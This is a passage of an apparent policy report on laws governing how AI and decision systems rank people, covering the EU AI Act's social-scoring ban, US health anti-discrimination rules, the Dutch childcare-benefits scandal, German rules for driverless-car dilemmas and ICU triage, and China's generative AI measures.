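The EU's AI Act goes further than equality law in one respect, because its ban on social scoring isn't limited to a list of protected groups. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the rating leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the person's behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. Both companies and public bodies have to obey it.

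The February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "personal characteristics" broadly, to include race and health but also income, profession and "employment or other legal status". This definition covers much of what the equality directives omit.

Most of the Commission's examples come from public administration. A welfare agency may not estimate the risk of fraud from the nationality of a claimant's spouse or from the claimant's performance at work. A city may not withdraw benefits from residents whom a system rates as untrustworthy because they return library books late or do too little volunteering. A labour agency that scores unemployed people for support may consider their age and education, but not their marital status or chronic illnesses. (The Commission compares this to a Polish system for profiling the unemployed, which Poland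 abandoned after it was found unconstitutional.)

The ban can also apply to preferential treatment. Moving some people up the queue for housing or resettlement moves others down, and the Commission says that such preferences may count as unfavourable treatment. A government that used an AI system to put well-behaved citizens first could therefore violate the ban even if it never penalised anybody.

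Anti-discrimination laws still allow many ways of ranking people. A lender may score customers by their income and debts, and an insurer may charge a driver more if a device in the car records speeding. In both cases the data is relevant to the decision, and the consequence is proportionate.

The European Commission's two examples from refugee camps are harder to reconcile. It says the ban may apply to a system that uses cameras and motion sensors to judge which migrants might abscond, but does not affect systems that use data from a camp, such as how well people followed the rules, to decide on resettlement or jobs. Both kinds of system rate refugees by their conduct in a camp. The Commission considers the second kind lawful because the data is relevant, provided that officials follow migration law.

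This exception for lawful purposes may weaken the ban, because a government can pass a law that declares certain data relevant. EU law would still require the treatment to be proportionate, but no court has yet decided how strict that requirement is. The guidelines won't settle the question, since a Commission official told reporters that they are "not legally binding", according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. By March 2026 nobody had announced a case, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

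### Duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act permits most systems that rank people but classes them as "high-risk", so developers and deployers must take precautions. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight areas of use, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The entry on essential services, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that help public authorities grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits and services, including healthcare.

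Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. These would include the self-fulfilling medical forecasts described earlier.

Some deployers must also assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, this duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers.

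European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health, which checking for bias often requires, so the AI Act contains an exception for finding and correcting bias. The exception originally covered only developers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended it to deployers and to other kinds of AI, such as tools that score permit applications. Nationality isn't on the list of sensitive data, so a benefits office that wants to check its system for bias against foreigners needs only an ordinary legal basis to use nationality data.

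The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. Systems for uses such as hiring and benefits now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The European Union said the delay was partly because technical standards were late. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

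The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since 2 February 2025, including by older systems, but it doesn't yet require developers of ordinary hiring or benefits tools to look for bias. A private employer that installs a tool in 2027 and never redesigns it may never have to meet the Act's pending duties for such tools.

### American rules on whose life counts

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but two federal health regulations from 2024 come closer than anything in Europe to prescribing how AI systems value lives.

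The first regulation implements Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids discrimination against disabled people by anyone who receives federal money, including almost every American hospital. Under the regulation, a hospital may not deny or limit treatment because it believes a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's, or that the patient will be a burden on others. A doctor may still decide that a treatment won't work for a particular patient.

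The regulation also restricts the use of the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a common measure in health economics. The measure counts a year in full health as 1 and a year with an illness or disability as less. A drug that extends life by ten years gives a patient in full health 10 QALYs. If a year with paralysis counts as 0.6, the same drug gives a paralysed patient only 6. An insurer that pays up to $100,000 per QALY would spend up to $1 million on the first patient and $600,000 on the second. Federally funded bodies may not deny or limit care by using a measure that discounts extra years of life in this way.

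This equal-treatment rule makes some decisions harder, because a health system that ignores quality of life needs another way to compare a drug that extends life with one that relieves pain. The rule has also mattered in practice. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Alabama dropped an old plan for rationing ventilators after federal civil rights officials intervened. The plan had named severe intellectual disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator.

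The other regulation implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use inputs that measure one of those traits, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The requirement covers AI as well as simple checklists.

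A hospital could fulfil its duty to search for tools with racial inputs and miss Optum's algorithm, which used costs and not race. The general prohibition on discrimination would still apply to the algorithm, but someone would have to notice the problem first. Neither regulation prohibits discrimination against people for being poor, homeless or undocumented, although language models recommended different care for "unhoused" patients in the emergency-room study described earlier.

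Both provisions were still in force at the end of 2025. That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the Section 1557 regulation on gender identity but left the part on decision tools in place. Texas and other states had sued over the Section 504 regulation in 2024, chiefly because of its approach to gender dysphoria and to care outside institutions. An administration can repeal either regulation through the usual rulemaking process, but only Congress can repeal the statutes behind them.

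### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal enforcement against disparate impact has shrunk since President Trump's executive order of April 2025. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules.

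The legal options for a person rejected by an algorithm depend on the statute. Workers can still sue employers for disparate impact under Title VII, because Congress wrote that standard into the law. Tenants can still bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act, but that right rests on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that Brookings considers vulnerable. The vote was five to four, and the court has since become more conservative.

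People who deal with schools, police departments and other bodies that receive federal money are in a weaker position. As Brookings explains, the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals can't bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI, so only the federal government can bring them. No private plaintiff could take over when the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations in December 2025. A police department whose software unintentionally sends more patrols to Black areas now faces less legal risk under federal law than it did in 2024.

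Disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, is still illegal, and the administration says it wants to enforce that ban. But when an AI system learns its priorities from data, seldom has anyone meant to discriminate. The doctrine that fits AI best is therefore disparate impact, which doesn't require intent, and the administration is retreating from it. States can fill some of the gap, as Colorado set out to do in 2024 with its own AI law.

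### Distinctions that the law permits or requires

These laws all allow a government to treat people differently by legal status when the decision is about that status. The UN Covenant, for example, protects everyone from discrimination in Article 26 but gives the right to vote to "every citizen" in Article 25. Governments may extend the vote to non-citizens, and New Zealand lets permanent residents vote in national elections once they have lived there for a year.

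Public benefits often depend on immigration status. Under a 1996 US law, many new permanent residents must wait five years for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. An AI system that processes Medicaid applications has to apply this rule even if its developer disagrees with it. But a different federal law requires hospitals with emergency departments to examine and stabilise anyone who arrives with an emergency, regardless of citizenship, though the patient's immigration status can determine who pays for the treatment.

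Veterans' preference is a clear example of a lawful priority rule. Under the traditional points system for American federal jobs, a veteran who passes the exam may get 5 extra points, or 10 with a disability from military service. A veteran who scores 89 can finish ahead of a civilian who scores 93. Massachusetts once went further and put every qualified veteran ahead of all other applicants. Nearly all of the state's veterans were men, so the rule kept many women out of good jobs. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1979 because the legislature had adopted it despite this effect, not in order to exclude women.

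US federal law bars many people with convictions for dishonesty from working in banks unless they get an exemption, and British law keeps certain offenders out of jobs with children. But a blanket rule against people with criminal records can amount to disparate impact. Brookings gives the example of a landlord who rejects everyone with an arrest or conviction. If the police in that area arrest Black people more often, a Black applicant can argue that the landlord should consider the details of each record, since the ban also excludes people with wrongful arrests, dropped charges or decades-old convictions.

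Under the law of war, armed forces may attack enemy combatants but not civilians, unless a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. An AI system that ignored this difference when helping to select targets would help its users commit war crimes. But once people are wounded and have stopped fighting, the first Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first, so a field hospital's triage system may not favor its own side's soldiers over the enemy's.

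Following a rule that AI systems must never distinguish people by legal status would be illegal in some settings. In others, it would abolish policies that voters chose, such as veterans' preference. A blanket rule against distinguishing people by social status would have the same problem. India reserves 15% of many central government jobs for people from the castes at the bottom of the old hierarchy, and English councils must give homeless people some preference when they allocate social housing. An AI system could not apply either policy without taking caste or homelessness into account.

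A narrower rule would work better. An AI system could consider a status only when a law makes it a condition of the particular decision. A Medicaid system could then check how long an applicant has been a permanent resident, but the hospital in the two-patient example couldn't give non-citizens a weight of 0.5, because no law makes citizenship a condition of the treatment.

This narrower rule has two weaknesses. First, a legislature can write an unjust condition into law, and the rule would then require the machine to apply it. International agreements like the Covenant restrain governments only if courts or voters take them seriously. Second, the rule does nothing about proxies, such as the insurance code in the two-patient example.

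### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

A Dutch case illustrates the difference between a legal condition and a prediction. Parents could get a state childcare benefit if, among other things, they were Dutch or lived in the country lawfully, so the tax authority, which paid the benefit, had a good reason to check an applicant's residence status. But it also used nationality to decide whom to suspect.

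The Dutch tax authority used a model to give applications a risk score, and staff examined those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input. Officials had also used nationality when looking for organised fraud. In May 2018 the tax authority still held records of a second nationality for 1.4 million people, although it should have deleted such data on Dutch citizens in 2014. The regulator called the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

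The fine was based on data protection law, which requires that an organisation need the data for its purpose. The regulator accepted that the authority had to know whether applicants were entitled to the benefit, but not that being foreign was a sign of fraud.

Officials kept a separate blacklist, known by its Dutch initials FSV, of more than 270,000 people they suspected of fraud. FPF notes that the regulator found no legal basis for the list and no sufficiently clear purpose. These findings led to a further fine of €3.7 million in April 2022.

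The tax authority often stopped the parents' benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded the return of everything it had paid, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a family had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused it a normal repayment plan. The national ombudsman criticised this treatment of 232 families in 2017, but there were tens of thousands of victims in all. The Dutch government promised each victim at least €30,000, then resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

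The European Commission's guidelines now give a system very similar to the Dutch tax authority's as an example of illegal social scoring, with low income and dual nationality among its criteria. A ban on using nationality would have spared many immigrant families the tax authority's scrutiny, but it would not have protected Dutch-born parents who faced the same officials over the same missing signature. The families were ruined by a harsh repayment policy that people had written.

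## What happened when Germany wrote rules for life-and-death choices?

Legislators wrote most anti-discrimination laws with jobs, homes and public services in mind, but Germany has also passed two laws about whom to save when not everyone can survive. The first, a 2021 law on driverless cars, is still in force. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the second, a 2022 law on intensive care, after less than three years, ruling that the national parliament had no power to pass it.

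### The rule for driverless cars

The German government wanted to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular service, the aim it gave in its 2021 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*. The bill became part of the Road Traffic Act. Under Section 1e(2), a vehicle that drives itself must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

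- It must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If some harm is unavoidable and the options threaten different things, such as a person and a parked car, it must consider how important each one is, and human life comes first.
- If every option endangers human life, it may not give anyone further weight because of personal characteristics.

The last condition is an unusually broad equal-treatment rule because the Act doesn't list which characteristics it covers. On a natural reading, a car that could distinguish a company director from a homeless person would have to treat them equally, even though few anti-discrimination statutes forbid ranking people by wealth or occupation. A car can't detect whether a pedestrian is a doctor or an asylum seeker unless somebody connects it to data that identifies people, and the rule removes any reason to build that connection for use in a crash.

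The Act gives engineers no rule on whether a car should kill one person to save several. Suppose a car can't stop in time and will kill five people if it continues or one if it swerves. The duty to reduce harm suggests that it should swerve, and the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics doesn't cover the size of a group. But most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids "offsetting" lives, which means sacrificing some people to save more. Parliament neither banned offsetting nor required cars to save the larger group.

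It is also unclear how the harm-reduction duty fits with the ban on using personal characteristics. Older people are more likely to die from the same impact. Suppose a car will hit either a 75-year-old, who would have a 30% chance of dying, or a 25-year-old, who would have a 10% chance. A car that minimises expected deaths would steer towards the younger person. One could argue that this breaks the rule because age decided the outcome, or that it doesn't because the Act forbids only "further" weighting. On the second reading, the car valued both lives equally and used age only to predict who would survive. The hospital's low forecast for patient A raised the same problem.

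### Passengers and everyone else

People who buy cars usually ride in them, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to protect occupants first. In 2016 a Mercedes manager suggested that the company's driverless cars would do so, and the company later distanced itself from the remark. In research published that year, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to buy one that protected its passengers.

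The German government responded with what lawyers call the "Mercedes rule", part of its 2022 decree on approving and operating driverless vehicles. When a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other road users or uninvolved bystanders, it must not treat protecting the people outside as less important than protecting those inside.

The decree protects only people outside the car, so a manufacturer could treat everyone equally or favour pedestrians over passengers. It has no rule about the number of people at risk, so it doesn't settle whether a car with one passenger should drive into a wall to avoid three cyclists.

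The strongest case for having the state write such rules is that they bind every manufacturer. If each manufacturer decided alone, a company that treated pedestrians fairly could lose customers to one that didn't, and pedestrians have no say in which car a stranger buys.

### Later changes and little traffic

*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists the main legal steps since 2021. The government allowed remote control of vehicles in 2025 and introduced a bill in early 2026 to simplify the terms for less advanced automation. Neither step is a new rule for dilemmas. The federal transport ministry's 2022 decree, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, was amended again by a law of 12 May 2026, according to its official text, so a manufacturer should check the current wording before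 relying on the Mercedes rule.

Few vehicles have had to follow these rules. They apply to cars that need no driver within an officially approved area, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste reported in May 2026 that such cars had not reached the German market in significant numbers. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval to sell less advanced systems, which hand control back to a driver, but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and weak demand. Many German cities are testing driverless public transport, and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis during 2026.

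Nobody yet knows whether the German rules have changed who survives a crash, but they do show how far a legislature could agree on life-and-death choices.

### The Ethics Commission's unresolved dispute

The rules in the Act come from an Ethics Commission that the federal transport minister set up in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, chaired the Commission, and its members included lawyers and philosophers. Three of the rules in its 2017 report cover accidents that a car can't avoid.

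Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, and parliament adopted it almost unchanged. According to Rule 8, no one can fully standardise a choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. The Commission based this warning on German criminal law's distinction between unlawful and culpable acts. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide the driver doesn't deserve punishment.

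The classic German example is from 1951, when the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a runaway freight car heading for a crowded passenger train. A railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official wasn't culpable. But excusing a person who had seconds to react is different from instructing thousands of cars to make the same choice, so the example doesn't show how to program them.

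Rule 9 has parts that are hard to reconcile. It strictly prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Yet under the same rule, general programming of cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't.

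The members couldn't agree on how to explain this. According to one passage of their report, a program to minimise victims could be compatible with human dignity because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk equally for every road user, everyone has a reason to want it, including the people it will eventually kill. The next passage rejects that conclusion, describing each individual as "sacrosanct" and denying that anyone has a duty to die for others, even if there is no other way to save them. But the report then suggests that when several people are already in immediate danger, saving as many of them as possible might be allowed.

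To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a region has a million road users and 100 crashes a year in which a car heading for three people could swerve into one instead. If the cars never swerve, 300 people die each year, and the average risk is 3 in 10,000. If they always swerve, 100 people die, and the risk falls to 1 in 10,000. Anyone who is equally likely to be any of the four people in such a crash is better off if the cars swerve.

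But people aren't equally likely to be in every position. Suppose that 100,000 of them always walk alone on the pavement, and that all the swerving cars hit someone from this group. Total deaths still fall from 300 to 100, but the solitary walkers' risk from these crashes rises from zero to 1 in 1,000 so that everyone else can be safer. The argument from shared benefit doesn't work for them, which is a good reason for the Commission's sentence about people who take no part in creating the risk.

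Parliament adopted Rule 9's ban on distinguishing between people by personal characteristics, but left out its ban on offsetting victims against one another and its general protection for uninvolved people. The Mercedes rule later restored a small part of that protection by barring a car from putting its occupants ahead of bystanders.

### The hijacked aircraft

An earlier Constitutional Court judgment influenced the Commission's debate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. The court struck down this power in February 2006.

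The court held that shooting down a plane with innocent people aboard violates their right to life and their dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save others. It rejected the reply that the passengers would soon die anyway, since the constitution protects a life however little of it remains. It also doubted that officials on the ground could know what was happening on board in time. The court would have allowed the state to shoot down a plane carrying only the attackers, who are responsible for the danger. (It found a second fault as well, because the constitution didn't let the federal government use military weapons for this purpose.)

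If the same reasoning applied to cars, no car could be programmed to steer into one person to save five. But a road accident differs from a hijacking in two ways. Shooting down a plane almost certainly kills everyone on board, while swerving only changes the probabilities, because the pedestrian may jump aside or survive. The official who orders the attack also chooses particular people to die, whereas a programmer writes a rule long before anyone knows whom it will affect.

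The aviation law weakens the argument about timing. Parliament wrote that law in advance too, when nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane and every citizen could have expected to be safer under it, but the court still struck it down. So anyone who wants cars to save the larger number also needs the argument about probability, or has to show that it matters that no official decides at the moment of the crash.

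The probability argument weakens as the risk rises. A 5% chance of hitting somebody is the kind of risk the law already tolerates in traffic, but at 95% the case looks much more like the plane. The Constitutional Court has not ruled on where the line between the two falls for a car's program.

Other European countries have more freedom than Germany on this question. The right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires governments to protect people from dangerous traffic, and it arguably permits a program that saves the larger number. Iris Eisenberger argues that such a program would also violate human dignity under Austrian law, but other lawyers in Austria disagree.

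### What two million people preferred

The public seems much less hesitant than German lawyers to base these choices on how many people would die. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues put pairs of crash outcomes on a website and asked visitors which one a driverless car should choose. Typically, the car could either stay in its lane and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups varied in size, age, sex, fitness and social status, among other things. More than two million people from over 200 countries and territories made about 40 million choices.

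The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants saved young characters over old ones about three times in four. The preference for higher social status was weaker but still large, with participants saving executives over homeless people about two times in three. They also spared criminals slightly less often than dogs.

| Question | Ethics Commission | German law | Moral Machine participants |
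|---|---|---|---|
| Should people come before animals? | Yes | Yes | Yes, strongly |
| Should the car save the larger group? | Members disagreed | Left open | Yes, strongly |
| Should the young come before the old? | No | No | Yes, strongly |
| Should high social status count? | No, if it is a personal feature | No, if it is a personal characteristic | Yes |
| Should occupants come before outsiders? | Not at the expense of the uninvolved | No | No, with a slight preference for pedestrians |

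The preferences about age and status didn't become German law, mainly because the constitution doesn't leave such questions to the majority. Its first article declares human dignity inviolable, and parliament can't amend that principle away. The authors of the constitution were responding to a regime that had ranked human lives and murdered disabled people as unworthy of living. (The Commission had also finished its work before the survey came out, although parliament passed the Act three years afterwards.)

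Critics give other reasons not to base legislation on the survey. The participants chose to visit the website, and they were disproportionately young, male and well educated. The questions presented every death as certain and included details about the victims that a car wouldn't have. Preferences also varied by country. The preference for saving high-status people was stronger in countries with more economic inequality, so a government that copied its citizens' answers might require cars to follow an existing social hierarchy.

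The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray made the most damaging objection in 2020, which was that the Moral Machine forced people to pick a group to save. When they gave people the option of treating both groups equally, most chose it when the groups differed by sex, age or social status. GPT-4o did the same when researchers offered it a neutral answer, as described earlier. Much of the apparent public demand for ranking people may therefore come from the forced choice.

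The survey also can't show whether it matters how a death is caused. In the philosophical debate that inspired it, Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson mostly took the right answers for granted and asked what explained them. Thomson noted that most people would let a bystander divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't let anyone push a man off a bridge to stop it, although both acts kill one person and save five. A survey result that people prefer five survivors to one doesn't explain that difference.

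Defenders of the survey reply that driverless cars need public acceptance, and that a government should at least know where its rules depart from what people expect. Awad and colleagues pointed out that an official who forbids cars to favour children should be ready to explain the decision after a child dies, but they did not argue that officials must follow the majority. This is a reasonable use for the survey. The survey also supports a narrower criticism of the German Act. Saving the larger number was one of the most popular preferences, and it doesn't rank people by who they are, yet Parliament neither accepted it nor gave reasons for rejecting it.

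### A duty to protect disabled patients

The intensive-care law governed doctors, not AI, but it dealt with the same question of whose life takes priority. The law failed, and a rule for AI could fail for the same reason.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, German doctors feared having to practise triage, the choice of whom to treat when there aren't enough intensive-care beds. Medical societies had recommended choosing by patients' prospects of survival, but no statute governed the choice. Several people with severe disabilities complained to the Constitutional Court that this left them unprotected. A doctor might assume that a disabled patient was unlikely to recover, or treat the disability itself as a sign of other illnesses.

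The court agreed in December 2021. The constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and the court held that the legislature had violated this rule by doing nothing and had to act without delay. The judges didn't object to choosing patients by their chance of surviving the current illness, but they thought additional criteria could lead to discrimination.

Parliament responded in December 2022 with Section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. *Germany* (2025), a report by the Library of Congress, explains that doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and not disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The rules applied only if an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage.

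Because Section 5c counted only "current and short-term" survival, doctors could not consider how long a patient would live after surviving the illness. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of surviving and would then probably live for three years, while another has a 50% chance and would live for forty. The first patient would have gotten the bed. The American lung score, by contrast, counts expected survival over the five years after a transplant.

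Section 5c also banned taking a bed or ventilator from one patient to give it to another with a better chance of survival. This protected frail patients who were already being treated. But it could mean that a patient with a 10% chance kept the last ventilator because he had arrived an hour before someone with an 80% chance.

### The court voids the law

Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged Section 5c. They argued that it interfered with their freedom of conscience and freedom to practise their profession. The Constitutional Court declared the section void in a decision dated 23 September 2025, and the federal law gazette published the ruling that November as *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025).

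The court rejected the complaint about conscience because the doctors hadn't described specific treatment decisions, but it accepted that Section 5c restricted how they practised medicine. Only a valid law can justify such a restriction, and the German constitution leaves lawmaking to the sixteen states unless it gives the federation the power. The federation may pass laws to fight infectious diseases, but a triage rule deals with a consequence of a disease rather than its spread. The court found no other federal power that covered the rule. Two of the eight judges dissented.

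After finding this fault, the court did not decide whether the content of Section 5c was constitutional. It didn't rule that doctors may consider age or disability, or that they may move a ventilator from one patient to another. The *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2026), from an alliance of disability organisations, stresses this point because people who read the headlines could easily conclude the opposite.

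The 2021 decision still stands, so disabled patients are still entitled to protection that no federal triage law now gives them. The Library of Congress describes two ways to provide it. The states could each pass their own rules, or the federation could try to regulate contracts between doctors and patients through its general equal-treatment statute. The lawmakers who wrote Section 5c had explicitly decided against the second approach.

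### What the states have done since

After the ruling, the federal and state disability commissioners called for quick and uniform state laws. In a position paper of November 2025, published by the Bayerischer Behindertenbeauftragter, Bavaria's commissioner, they warned against a patchwork in which a patient's protection depends on where the patient lives. In December, Berlin's state government accepted that the states were now responsible and also said that all sixteen should have the same rules, in its answers to the Green politician Catrin Wahlen in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025).

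Some politicians didn't want to wait for that. In January 2026 the Christian Democrats in Bremen's parliament asked the city-state's government, in a motion titled *Menschenwürde garantieren*, for a binding rule at once, with a temporary one until the states agreed on common standards. They wanted to ban disadvantaging people because of age, chronic illness or origin, as well as disability.

The Deutscher Behindertenrat went further in April. It wants the states to keep the ban on withdrawing treatment, to exclude life expectancy and quality of life as criteria, and to give patients a trained representative in each hospital. Its most radical demand is that doctors not compare survival chances among patients who all have a real chance of surviving intensive care, because it believes such comparisons invite discrimination.

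Meeting that demand would lead to more deaths. Suppose 100 beds each have two candidates, one with a 90% chance of survival and one with a 30% chance. Giving every bed to the stronger candidate saves about 90 people, whereas drawing lots saves about 60. The council could answer that the forecasts may be biased against disabled people, and that a patient with a 30% chance has as much to lose as anyone. The Ethics Commission's dispute raised the same question of whether to save the larger number. Section 5c gave priority to the patients most likely to survive, which saves more people over many cases, while the road traffic law doesn't settle the question.

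In June 2026, nine months after the Constitutional Court voided the federal triage law, the state health ministers discussed triage at their conference. The Gesundheitsministerkonferenz (2026) resolved, with no votes against, that a law must protect disabled people and give doctors legal certainty. The ministers didn't adopt a draft but decided to commission a legal opinion on what the states may do, what a law must contain at a minimum, and how to word it. The opinion will also examine whether a federal law is necessary after all.

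### A duty without the power to fulfil it

The two triage decisions are consistent, because a state can have a duty to set priorities even if one of its levels of government lacks the power to do so. In 2021 the court held that the state owed disabled patients a law, and in 2025 it held that the federal parliament had lacked the power to write the law it had passed. Together, the decisions left disabled patients without the law the court had demanded.

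The rule for driverless cars hasn't faced this obstacle, because the German constitution expressly lets the federation regulate road traffic. The federation's power to direct an AI system therefore depends partly on how lawyers classify what the system does. A federal rule about the safety of medical software might be valid, but one about which patient the software should recommend could fail as an attempt to regulate medical practice, even though it is addressed to the software and not the doctor.

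Section 5c indirectly prevented hospitals from leaving the choice to a program, because two doctors had to examine the patients and agree. The doctors might still have consulted one, and as in the two-patient example, a model that predicts survival could repeat old discrimination from its training records. The health ministers' resolution doesn't mention software, so the states may end up with a triage law that requires doctors to ignore disability but doesn't require anyone to check the forecasts they use.

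Uniform rules can also take longer to make in a federation, because each state can delay the others. By June 2026, four and a half years after the court told the legislature to act without delay, the states had agreed on how to split the bill for the legal opinion.

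## How do China and other states direct what models value?

China's government gives AI developers far more detailed orders than Germany's gives carmakers, but most of those orders concern what a chatbot may say. None of China's main AI rules specifies whose life or interests a model should count for more, so they aren't priority rules like the 0.5 weight in the two-patient example.

### Two duties in one article

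In July 2023 seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Article 4, in the English version in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers and users to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that, for example, incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity or promotes ethnic hatred. Providers must also take effective measures against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data, train models and run services. The listed grounds are race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession and health.

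The core socialist values are an official list of twelve, including equality, justice and patriotism. Article 4 contains no instruction for models to prefer anyone, and it also lists nationality as a ground of discrimination, although someone could read patriotism as an instruction to put Chinese citizens first.

The government softened the first duty slightly before adopting it. The April 2023 draft, as translated in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, required generated content to "reflect" the values. An answer about tax forms or calculus can hardly reflect them, though it can easily avoid contradicting them. Translators differ on how much the final text changed. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* still requires the content itself to adhere to the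 values.

The second duty is an equal-treatment rule. Its list of protected traits is in some ways broader than those in British or American law, because it includes profession and region. Region matters in China because a family's household registration affects which schools and public services it can use. The list doesn't mention registration status, wealth or criminal records, although the words "such as" allow for other traits. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI regulation in 2024, called the duty binding but non-specific. Developers have to take effective measures against discrimination, but Article 4 doesn't define discrimination or explain how to measure it.

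A bigger limitation is that the Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a hospital builds a model to help its own doctors choose between patients, Article 4 probably doesn't apply, even though that model would have more influence over who gets treated than any public chatbot.

### How a model passes the test

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and supports the official process for testing and registering models. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the standard by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek among the drafting organisations, so some of the companies subject to the standard helped to write it.

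The standard lists 31 risks, of which eight are violations of core socialist values and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other fourteen include copyright infringement, defamation and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The discrimination grounds are nearly the same as in Article 4, but the standard has no separate entry for race and adds one for "other types" of discrimination.

Developers write their own test questions, covering every language and format that the service supports, and update them at least once a month. The standard's reference method has three tests:

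| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The third test stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Its questions must cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

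The 90% threshold applies to all the risks together, which leaves a lot of room for discrimination. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each kind of discrimination, or 450 in total. If a bank of 2,000 has only that minimum, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 225 of them. A model could give discriminatory answers to 100 of those, or 44%, and still pass the first test if all its other answers were clean. (The same arithmetic applies to political content, where the minimum is 400 questions. The refusal test would catch some of the worst failures of both kinds.)

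The content test can also miss unequal treatment, because its pass rate counts answers one at a time. Suppose a model advises a scan for a patient it takes to be a lawyer, and rest for an otherwise identical patient it takes to be a migrant worker. Neither answer contains anything discriminatory, and the difference appears only when someone compares them. A model could therefore pass the test with an exchange rate between the two groups that is far from 1.

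Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. It doesn't set a deadline, but in practice the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, expects developers to file before they open a service to the public. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* counts 48 new services and 46 applications that completed the process in January and February 2026. For March and April, Digital Policy Alert counts 72 new services and 49 applications.

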